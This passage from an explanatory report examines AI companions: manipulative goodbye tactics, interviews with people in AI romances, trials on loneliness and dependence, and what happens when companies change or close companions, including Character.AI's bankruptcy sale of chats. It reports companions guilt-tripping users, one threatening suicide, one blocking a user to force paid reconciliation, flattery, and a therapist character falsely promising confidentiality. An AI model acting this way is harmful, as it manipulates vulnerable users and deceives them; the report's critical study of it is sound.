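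The teasing hook did not provoke the same reaction. Its rating for leaving the app was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply's, and participants were no keener to warn others. They did rate the hook as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but this apparently didn't bother them enough to make them want to leave. De Freitas's own data therefore suggest something slightly different from what he tells Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, which is that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation.

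Noticing manipulation may still protect users somewhat. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research for a talk by De Freitas, reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people chatting when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. But users can't be relied on to drive the tactic out of the market. If they react badly only to the crude replies, a company that tracks its metrics will drop those and keep the curiosity hook, which is the most effective and the least resented. De Freitas suggests to Karpas that regulators may therefore want to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable.

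All of this evidence comes from people's reactions to one exchange in a fictional app. It is easy to say you would delete an app when you have no history with the character. Existing users might tolerate much more, as people do in relationships.

### Sixteen relationships

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also looked back through their chats and shared extracts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. Six participants had used only general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

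Several participants described companions that seemed to need looking after. When a student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he ended up asking what was worrying it. Another participant's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved it, and wouldn't believe her when she swore that she did. She knew this was partly the platform nudging her to chat, but she had also come to think that the companion might need company more than she did, since it could feel "alive" only while she was writing to it.

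This guilt was missing from the 15-minute experiment. The participants in this study had known their companions for one month to two years, and some felt responsible for them. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, it said it had missed her.

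In one case, a young woman's AI boyfriend would act angry during arguments and block her, and she had to win him back. The app allowed a limited number of free messages a day. Arguments used them up quickly, and then she had to pay to make peace.

A woman who used Character.AI reported that her companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the companion on a character with a mental illness, from a book the woman didn't know. It seemed like a gentleman at first, but later insulted her and told her what not to wear to a party. She knew it wasn't real but was still frightened, and has been afraid to try another AI relationship since.

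Not everything in the interviews fits the paper's title. The companion of the woman who deleted Replika had also encouraged her to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it in the meantime. A man who could discuss being autistic with his companion thought it was worth the $40 he paid. Good listeners also ask follow-up questions, which Chen and Hiniker list as "endless coaxing", but these companions asked them after nearly every message and so never let the conversation end naturally.

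Sixteen people are enough to show that a behaviour exists and to describe in detail what it is like to experience, but far too few to show how common it is. One of the 16 (6%) reported a suicide threat, but even if they had been a random sample of users, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%. The sample wasn't random, because Chen and Hiniker recruited through online forums and approached some people who had posted about their relationships. Participants also chose which extracts to share. People with dramatic stories may have been more eager to tell them, while others may have left out whatever embarrassed them most.

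The study also proposes the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that use people's impulse to build and tend relationships against their own interests. The term is useful because it connects a character's pleading with a paid reconciliation. But Chen and Hiniker go further, claiming that the companions are "designed" to hold on to users, which interviews with users can't establish.

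### Designed, learned or copied from fiction?

Companies build paywalls and daily rewards into their apps. They also built 67 of the 171 human-like cues that Rauh and colleagues found, which were part of the interface. Another 84 were in content that a model had generated, and a reply that begs the user not to leave usually belongs with these. Such a reply looks the same whether the company instructed the model to keep people talking, or the model learned to write it from training that rewards longer conversations or from the many stories and role-plays in which lovers beg each other to stay.

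Some of the clinging clearly comes from the fictional roles the models play. Linky has a whole category for "yandere" characters, a type from Japanese comics and animation whose love is obsessive and often violent. The male character who threatened suicide came from a novel. A model that plays such a character well will act clingy, and some users choose the character for that reason. The choice of character may also have affected the farewell audit, since for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers picked popular characters that happened to appear on the screen. The rates for those apps therefore reflect the characters as well as the companies' models.

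Some evidence also suggests that companies have not carefully optimised these goodbyes. The two most common tactics in the audit, complaining that the user is leaving too soon and acting hurt, had the smallest effects in the experiment. The most effective tactic, the teasing hook, made up only 16% of manipulative replies. Hooks would probably be more common if training had selected replies that delay departures. Chai's researchers have openly described training on whether users keep writing, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five companion apps that used such tactics. But that training dates from 2023 and the audit from around 2025, and a company might train for return visits rather than longer goodbyes.

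Clingy behavior could also spread among characters without any instruction or training. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot show how much use each character gets and reward the creators of popular ones. If a jealous character attracts more messages than an easy-going one, it becomes more visible, and other creators have a reason to copy it. A company's decision to rank characters by use could therefore encourage jealousy even if nobody there asked for it.

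Experiments could separate these explanations. Suppose Maya pleads with her user not to log off. The company could remove its own instructions and rerun the same conversation. If the pleading stops, the instructions were responsible. The company could also replace Maya's description with that of a calmer character, to see whether the persona makes the difference. If she still pleads after both changes, the cause is probably in the model, and the company could compare copies from before and after it trained the model on users' behaviour. If pleading was already common in the earlier copy, it must have come from somewhere else, most likely the text the model first learned from. Each test would need hundreds of goodbyes, because replies can vary by chance.

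Outsiders can do part of this by giving the same character to several models. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models with matched companion characters in multi-turn conversations. The risks grew as conversations went on, and models with strong overall safety could still fail on harms specific to relationships. A good general safety score therefore gives little assurance that a model will let a user leave. General-purpose chatbots need testing too. The ChatGPT user in Chen and Hiniker's study had a companion that expressed worry about being dropped. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, included ChatGPT and Gemini alongside Replika in its study of dark patterns.

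Only the company has the instructions, the earlier versions of the model and the results of its own tests on users. Those records would also show how hard the problem is to fix. If the app has been instructed to delay goodbyes, the company can quickly delete the instruction and write a plain goodbye. If the behaviour comes from training, the company has to change what the training rewards. If it comes from characters that users have written, the company has to decide whether someone who asks for a jealous lover should still be able to leave without the character protesting.

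## Do AI companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Most experiments lasting up to a week find that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness, but most of those lasting several weeks find no benefit. In the largest of the longer experiments, daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier.

Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. Someone can live alone without being lonely, or feel lonely in a marriage, so the better studies measure the feeling separately from time spent with others.

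### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared talking to an earlier version of the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes with other ways of spending that time. Some participants typed messages to another participant, some used YouTube, and some sat alone with no phone, person or pet. Another group talked to Jessie after the researchers told them it was human. The table shows average loneliness on a 100-point scale.

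| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The researchers conclude that only talking to a person worked as well as talking to the chatbot. The comparison with YouTube is weak, however. The fall in loneliness in the YouTube group of 37 people narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), and a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The human partner was also a stranger from a website for paid online tasks, which is a low standard for human company.

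In a second, week-long experiment, 314 of the people who finished had talked for 15 minutes a day to a newer version of Jessie that remembered earlier chats, and 362 had only reported how lonely they felt. Averaged over the week, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). It was about 5.5 points lower after a conversation than in the comparison group. But loneliness declined over the week in the comparison group too, and the gap between the groups didn't grow. Each conversation seems to have brought some relief that didn't build up from day to day.

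### The role of feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think Jessie works mainly by making people feel heard, meaning that someone has received their thoughts with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. Jessie was caring, the second was formal and unemotional, and the third would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

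Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the formal assistant, and hardly changed with the third chatbot. People rated how heard they felt at 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage over the formal assistant as conversational skill did. That analysis relies on ratings people gave after the chat, so someone whose mood had improved for another reason might also have rated Jessie as a better listener.

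Asking people how lonely they are before a chat may reveal what the experiment is about, so the researchers ran another version with 713 people and asked only afterwards. Average loneliness was 25.6 after a chat with Jessie and 36.9 after a chat with the chatbot for grammar and arithmetic (d = 0.40).

None of these experiments varied how much Jessie agreed with people. In the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery made people feel better understood, so a sycophantic companion might relieve loneliness just as much while giving worse advice.

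### Several weeks of daily conversation

Studies that measure loneliness after several weeks, rather than straight after a chat, find less evidence of relief. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment there with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student had one daily task: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

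The researchers had instructed the chatbot to listen actively and show empathy, but loneliness fell by only about 2% among those who used it, the same as among those who kept the journal, according to 404 Media. One possible reason is that a human peer can connect someone to a wider social circle, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests. A fellow student can also meet someone for lunch.

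Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested Replika, whereas the UBC team built its own chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either using Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community. But with about 78 people left in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly d = 0.45 or more, so it could easily have missed a benefit or harm as small as the relief in the week-long experiment.

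Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not after three. This could mean the app encouraged them to seek people out, or that it left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

In the trial, the benefits people perceived also differed from those researchers could measure. Participants who saw Replika as more human-like were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with friends and family, but their social health scores were no better than other participants'.

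### The French experiment

The clearest evidence of harm is in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). The researchers asked half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The AI group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample size as 12,365 and adds that the AI group saw less of friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

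Because participants were randomly assigned to have these conversations, the result is stronger evidence than a survey would provide. But a very large trial can detect very small effects. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that 8,000 participants would let them detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A change of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile, so a statistically significant harm may still be too small for people to notice.

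The instructions also meant that the AI group differed from the control group in two ways, since its members both talked to a machine and had to think about personal matters every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". Writing about one's troubles every evening might do the same, and a third group that kept a diary would have helped to separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of thinking about personal matters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, too, a month of personal conversations left people very slightly worse off emotionally than a month of political ones.

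A newer experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), used a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses to compare people who gave up AI assistants for 14 days with people who gave them up for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. Participants had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too attached to a companion to accept that amount. The extension also blocked AI for every purpose. People who could no longer ask a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet may have asked a colleague, so the increase in social contact may have little to do with companionship.

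### Why heavy users did worse in the OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports two kinds of result from a month-long trial of ChatGPT by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, and only one kind can show cause and effect. The trial is often cited as evidence that heavy use makes people lonely.

The researchers compared text with voice and also randomly assigned the 981 participants to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Over more than 300,000 messages, neither the topic nor the voice had a significant effect on loneliness or the other outcomes. Everyone used ChatGPT, so this part of the trial can't show whether using it was better than not using it.

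The other result is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The amount of use was not randomly assigned, and the same events that make people lonely can also make them talk more. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on any of 100 participants, but 20 of them go through a break-up during the month. Those 20 talk to it for 20 minutes a day and finish with an average loneliness score of 60, while the other 80 talk for five minutes a day and finish with an average of 40. The heavy users are 20 points lonelier entirely because of the break-ups.

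Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't solve this, because the break-ups came later. To find the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign people a number of minutes and make sure they kept to it. OpenAI also ran an automated analysis of almost 40 million conversations, described in The Star's *Generative AI* (2025), but those users also chose how much to talk, so the larger sample doesn't solve the problem.

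### What happens over a year

Studies that follow people for longer at least show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in Psychological Science, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People whose chatbot use increased tended to become lonelier, and people who felt less socially connected tended to use chatbots more later.

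Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Lack of connection, measured on a broader and more stable scale, predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection on that scale. Because the two findings rely on different measures, they don't clearly show a vicious circle. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

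*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and less interaction with people appeared to explain the link. Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully make up for so many missing responses, especially if people dropped out because they were doing very well or very badly.

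### Companionship and confiding on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, give a more detailed picture of Character.AI users at one point in time. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in August 2026. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also shared their chats, a total of 464,687 messages.

Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the chatbot they used most. Researchers who ask only about motives may therefore miss many relationships.

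People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (a difference of 0.48 on the study's scale). Zhang and colleagues also report that this gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively. That sounds as though heavier use goes with greater unhappiness among companionship users, but their figures show something else:

change in well-being with more intensive use, other users = +0.30

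change in well-being with more intensive use, companionship users = 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

The gap widened because well-being was higher among intensive users with other motives, while it stayed about level among companionship users. The measure of intensity also included attitudes such as pride in using chatbots (Stanford, 2026), and cheerful people may simply be more inclined to feel proud of what they do.

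The pattern for self-disclosure, or willingness to share personal information, is more worrying. By the same calculation, well-being rises slightly with more disclosure among other users (+0.08) but falls among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Confiding in other people usually goes with closer relationships and better well-being.

The difference may arise because a chatbot can't confide in return as a friend would. But in the chats that users shared, the most revealing conversations were often about emotional distress (60.8%) or suicidal thoughts (18.0%). People in that state have more painful things to disclose, and they would probably report low well-being even if confiding in the chatbot helped them. The link with disclosure was also clear only when the researchers classified people by their stated motive, not by how they described the relationship.

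Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey that casts doubt on the hope that companions make up for a lack of friends. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but there was no sign that this offset the lower well-being that goes with a small social network. The headline's suggestion that companions may worsen loneliness goes further than a survey taken at one time can support.

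### Do lonely people seek companions, or do companions replace people?

Loneliness might lead people to turn to AI for company, and having that company might lead them to see less of others. Both could happen at once, and surveys are consistent with either. HCHE (2025), a health economics centre in Hamburg, reports a survey of nearly 3,300 people in which those who had personal conversations with AI at least weekly were lonelier and more isolated than those who never did. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions.

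The evidence is fairly consistent that lonely people seek out chatbots, but the evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier depends much more on the French experiment, which asked people to use AI tools of their own choosing whether or not they wanted company. The effect could be weaker, or a good deal stronger, for someone who has chosen Replika and looks forward to talking to it.

A short daily chat with an AI companion takes too little time to crowd out friends. If it does reduce contact with them, a more likely reason is that people feel they have already talked about their day, or no longer expect a friend to listen as well as the chatbot does. Ibrahim and colleagues found small changes of this kind in a three-week study of a flattering chatbot, though participants spent as much time with others as before.

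Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes experiments in which students imagined using emotionally responsive chatbots. The students expected the chatbots to raise their personal well-being and lower their social well-being, so the results can't establish that anyone withdrew from friends.

### Drifting from people to AI

Many people who confide in AI weren't looking for a companion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe how someone might ask for help with a tense email, mention being upset with a colleague and receive a sympathetic reply. If the reply is better than expected, they may go back to the chatbot the next time they are upset. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make similar ones more likely later.

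Their main evidence comes from the OpenAI and MIT trial. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. The table shows how their preferences changed.

| Assigned conversations | Preference for people | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

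Because the topics were assigned at random, personal conversations probably caused some of this shift. It's less clear that the shift was harmful. Participants may have learned, correctly, that ChatGPT is useful for some personal problems, and a preference stated in a survey may not change whom they call after a bad day. In the same trial, the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, though a month may be too short for such an effect to appear.

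*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users of general-purpose chatbots begin seeking social and emotional support within a few days. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to identify when this shift becomes risky. They are studying court documents, because ordinary conversations are private, and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Court cases can show how a relationship went wrong, but they leave out people who confided in a chatbot briefly and then lost interest.

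### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Researchers also disagree about whether to call a strong tie to a chatbot attachment, emotional dependence or addiction. In psychology, attachment is a bond with a particular figure whom someone turns to for comfort, and it is a normal part of life. Emotional dependence means relying on a system for emotional support in a way that is hard to give up or that displaces other support. Addiction usually implies that people have lost control over a behaviour and continue it despite serious harm.

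Studies often blur these distinctions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, cites one paper that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. Other research treats feeling "incomplete" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond. Someone who misses Maya might feel that way, but so might a programmer who can't finish her work without a chatbot.

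The questionnaires have the same weakness. Many are adapted from scales for social media or smartphone addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some newer scales may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on AI for practical tasks, while others measure strong attachment without checking for dependence. Counting hours of use doesn't show who is dependent either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that two people can use a companion equally often when one merely enjoys it and the other needs it to manage distress.

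Some users describe something close to addiction. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports a study of 318 Reddit posts that found all six components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and conflict over wanting to stop. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but the study can't show how common the problem is, because people who are struggling have more reason to post. It also can't show how many teenagers had all six components at once.

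Shen (2026) notes that critics see too little evidence of serious consequences to speak of chatbot addiction, but warns that real problems could go undiagnosed. To justify the term, researchers would need to follow users long enough to see whether they repeatedly try and fail to stop, and whether their chatbot use harms their work, sleep or relationships. Many users evidently can stop, since 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey no longer used chatbots at all.

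### Who seems to benefit?

The evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness is strongest for short periods of about 15 minutes. The most encouraging trial of lasting benefits tested a well-being app for students rather than an AI companion. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over six weeks in both groups, but it fell faster among students with the app, who also felt a stronger sense of belonging. By the sixth week, they reported more positive emotions (d = 0.33). They used the app about three and a half days a week, so frequent contact may matter less than what an app encourages people to do.

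Very lonely people may also benefit, though the evidence is less certain. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes severely lonely Chinese college students who became less lonely after one, three and five months of using Replika. But people chosen for severe loneliness will often improve somewhat anyway, since some were having an unusually bad time when the study began.

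Older people with few opportunities to meet others may also benefit from AI companions. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and loneliness declined, but describes no comparison group. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told Fortune that such a chatbot won't replace the richness of human relationships, "but it's not nothing."

A few people may benefit much more than any average suggests. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Nobody can know what those users would have done without it. But if even some of them are right, a trial that measures only average loneliness could miss the app's most important effect.

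## What happens when a company changes or closes a companion?

People who find comfort in a companion depend on a company to keep running it. The company can replace the model, remove a feature or shut down the service, sometimes overnight. Some users then write about the loss as if it were a break-up or a death. Their grief shows that they valued the companion, but it does not show that anyone misled them. Private conversations can also outlast the company that collected them and pass to a buyer, as may soon happen at Character.AI.

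### What a companion needs in order to last

Maya consists of a language model, a set of instructions and a file of notes, and the company can change each of these separately. If it switches to a cheaper model, Maya keeps her name and can still mention the chemistry exam, but her jokes may be different. If it deletes old notes, she sounds the same but asks her user again what he is studying. If a new instruction rules out romance, she looks the same but stops acting as his girlfriend and treats him like a polite acquaintance would. If the company turns off its servers, he can no longer write to her, even if he has saved every message.

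He can't keep the old Maya by refusing an update, because the model runs on the company's computers. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home avoids most of these risks, but few people get their companions that way.

When companion companies are short of money, they often cut memory first. In April 2026 the companion app Chai limited chat history to 14 days without warning users, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). One user lost a vampire story that had just been getting good. Chai seems to have made the change to save money, since its founder had earlier blamed computing bills when the app ended free access in more than 20 countries.

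### A removed feature

In February 2023 Replika abruptly stopped its characters from taking part in erotic role-play. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected paying adults in other countries. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some of them felt romantically rejected. Their reaction is understandable, because the character had the same name and appearance as the day before but now refused advances it had always accepted. Users could not tell from the conversation that the refusals came from a new company filter rather than a partner's change of heart.

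Luka, the company behind Replika, restored the feature in March 2023 for people who had joined before February. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

Character.AI gave more warning when it removed a feature. In late October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime, with further cuts to follow (Fortune, 2025). Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that some teenagers were still distressed. Both companies acted under pressure to protect minors. A rule that prevents new attachments can still hurt people who already have one, even with a few weeks' notice.

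### A changed model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but many users did not expect to lose GPT-4o. They protested online, many under the slogan "keep4o", and within days OpenAI gave the model back to paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and users protested again. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that is hundreds of thousands of people because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

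GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic, so some users were mourning the quality critics had wanted OpenAI to reduce. A company that makes a flattering chatbot more honest should expect some users to feel they have lost a friend.

Julian De Freitas and his colleagues used the Replika and GPT-5 updates as natural experiments, events that researchers don't control but whose timing lets them compare before and after. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update. The study appeared in Nature Human Behaviour, and Boles gives these results:

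| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". People who complain about a redesigned map or email app don't usually describe it this way.

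The percentages describe posts, not users. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative. If the unhappy users post four times as often after an update and nobody else changes, the negative share rises to 520 out of 1,390, or 37%. That would match nearly all of the increase on the Replika forum, though no contented user became unhappy. The mental health figures are narrower still, covering only posts that already expressed a loss. They count terms such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which are not diagnoses.

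Reactions were stronger on the Replika forum, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But Replika's change was also more sudden, and it made characters refuse something users asked for. Two events are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. De Freitas expects people who post on such forums to react more strongly than the average user.

### Robots that stopped working

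Social robots whose abilities depend on a server can fail in the same way. Cynthia Breazeal, who had felt a sense of loss when she left Kismet at MIT, later founded the company that made Jibo, a tabletop robot for the home. Jibo went on sale in 2017, and the company ran out of money a year later. In 2019 Jibo robots began telling their owners that the servers behind most of their abilities would soon shut down. The robots thanked their owners for having them around and then danced.

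Moxie, a robot companion for children, also ran on the servers of its maker, Embodied. The company closed after a funding round failed, and in January 2025 the robots lost their ability to hold a conversation. Engineers and parents restored some functions with free software called OpenMoxie, but families had to know about it and be able to install it.

Sony's robot dog AIBO, marketed as a "friend for life," lasted longer because its program was stored in the robot itself. Sony stopped making the original AIBO in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014, but owners could keep a dog running for as long as they could find parts. A Buddhist temple in Japan held funerals for dogs that would be taken apart to repair others.

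A company may close a companion because it is unsafe. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes two entrepreneurs who ran AI personas on Instagram and shut the project down after finding that some users were close to homelessness or thinking about self-harm, while a few were chatting incessantly. That was probably responsible, but the heaviest users lost their companion just as they would have in a bankruptcy.

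### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US process that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it hoped to find a buyer who would continue the platform, and that it would close the platform if it could not find one. Subscriptions and billing continued. The company also reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and linked to support resources.

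The company had millions of devoted users but was not profitable. Its computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures 404 Media found in a declaration by the chief executive. The company cut computing to about $7 million a month in 2026, partly by adapting open models instead of developing its own, but was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Every message costs money to answer, so a devoted user who pays nothing can cost the company more than a casual one.

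*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which the company published on 2 December, reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the brand, the website and apps, the AI models and other assets with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, but not to the app or users' chats. The judge still has to approve both deals at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

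The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning bid included $24.7 million in cash. The platform was losing about that much every three months. The new owner will have to spend less, earn more or keep covering losses, so users' characters could survive the sale but change soon afterwards.

The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. The judge accepted that choice on condition that the company reveal who was behind it, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

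### Who gets the conversations?

Character.AI plans to transfer adults' accounts, characters and chat histories along with the platform, so that people can carry on where they left off. It denies that this amounts to selling data to a data buyer, and says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them.

When a companion changes owners, it can keep remembering its users only if the new owner gets the record of what they told it. Someone who confided in a character might very much want it to remember them and still not want an unfamiliar investment firm to have that record.

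The contract that the opening bidder signed in November offered little reassurance. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that it required a court order allowing chats to be transferred without further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The December announcement says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to high standards of safety and privacy, but whether users could enforce that depends on the final contract and the court's order.

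In late November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed terms for auctioning Character.AI users' private chats. Their filing concerned more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The chats include sexual conversations and disclosures about self-harm and eating disorders. The company's files link the chats to profiles, IP addresses and, for users it had flagged, risk scores.

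The attorneys general pointed out that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data, although Character.AI's privacy policy had said the company did not sell personal information for money. They asked the court to reject the proposed terms and the opening bidder, keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale, and attach conditions protecting users.

Excluding under-18 accounts meets part of this demand, but a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult may still be counted as one. The models are also for sale, and the company has said it trains them on users' conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, and wants the court to pause the sale until the court knows how the company built the models. There are precedents for going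 further. In 2022, an order sought by the US Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data from children under 13.

### Does grief mean that users were misled?

People can grieve without having held any false belief about what they lost. Dog owners, for example, know that their dogs will die and still grieve. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants became sadder about parting from their AI as the study came to an end. When the sitcom *Friends* finished in 2004, the communication researchers Keren Eyal and Jonathan Cohen surveyed 279 students. Those with the strongest bond to a favourite character were the most distressed, though presumably none of them thought the character knew who they were.

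An online game is a closer comparison, since it also runs on a company's servers and players may spend years in it. After NCSoft announced in 2012 that it would close *City of Heroes*, players gathered inside the game with torches to protest. They were losing a place and a routine as well as their characters, and the loss hurt even though nobody had deceived them about what the game was.

Losing a companion differs from losing a television series, which usually gets a final episode and can be watched again. A companion can stop in the middle of a conversation that the user was helping to write. After an update, it may still be there under the same name but behave like a different character. Replika has also promised users, in its slogan, a companion "always here to listen and talk", whereas television characters don't make that promise to individual viewers.

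Whether a user was misled depends on what he expected, whether the company encouraged him to expect it, and what he did as a result. Suppose a man pays for a lifetime subscription because his companion, Maya, says she will never leave. He was misled, even if he gets over her within a week of the company closing. Another man who enjoys talking to Maya but knows the company could close any month has not been misled, even if he cries when it does.

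Researchers can't distinguish these two men using Reddit posts written after an update. They would learn more by asking users beforehand how long they expect a companion to last and who they think would get their chats if the company failed. They could then compare the answers with the terms of service and with what the characters had said.

Confidentiality is easier to judge because grief isn't involved. When consumer groups tested a Character.AI character that posed as a therapist, it promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Character.AI stored those conversations on its servers, so the promise was false even before any sale of the chats.

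## Which design choices avoid promising more than the system can sustain?

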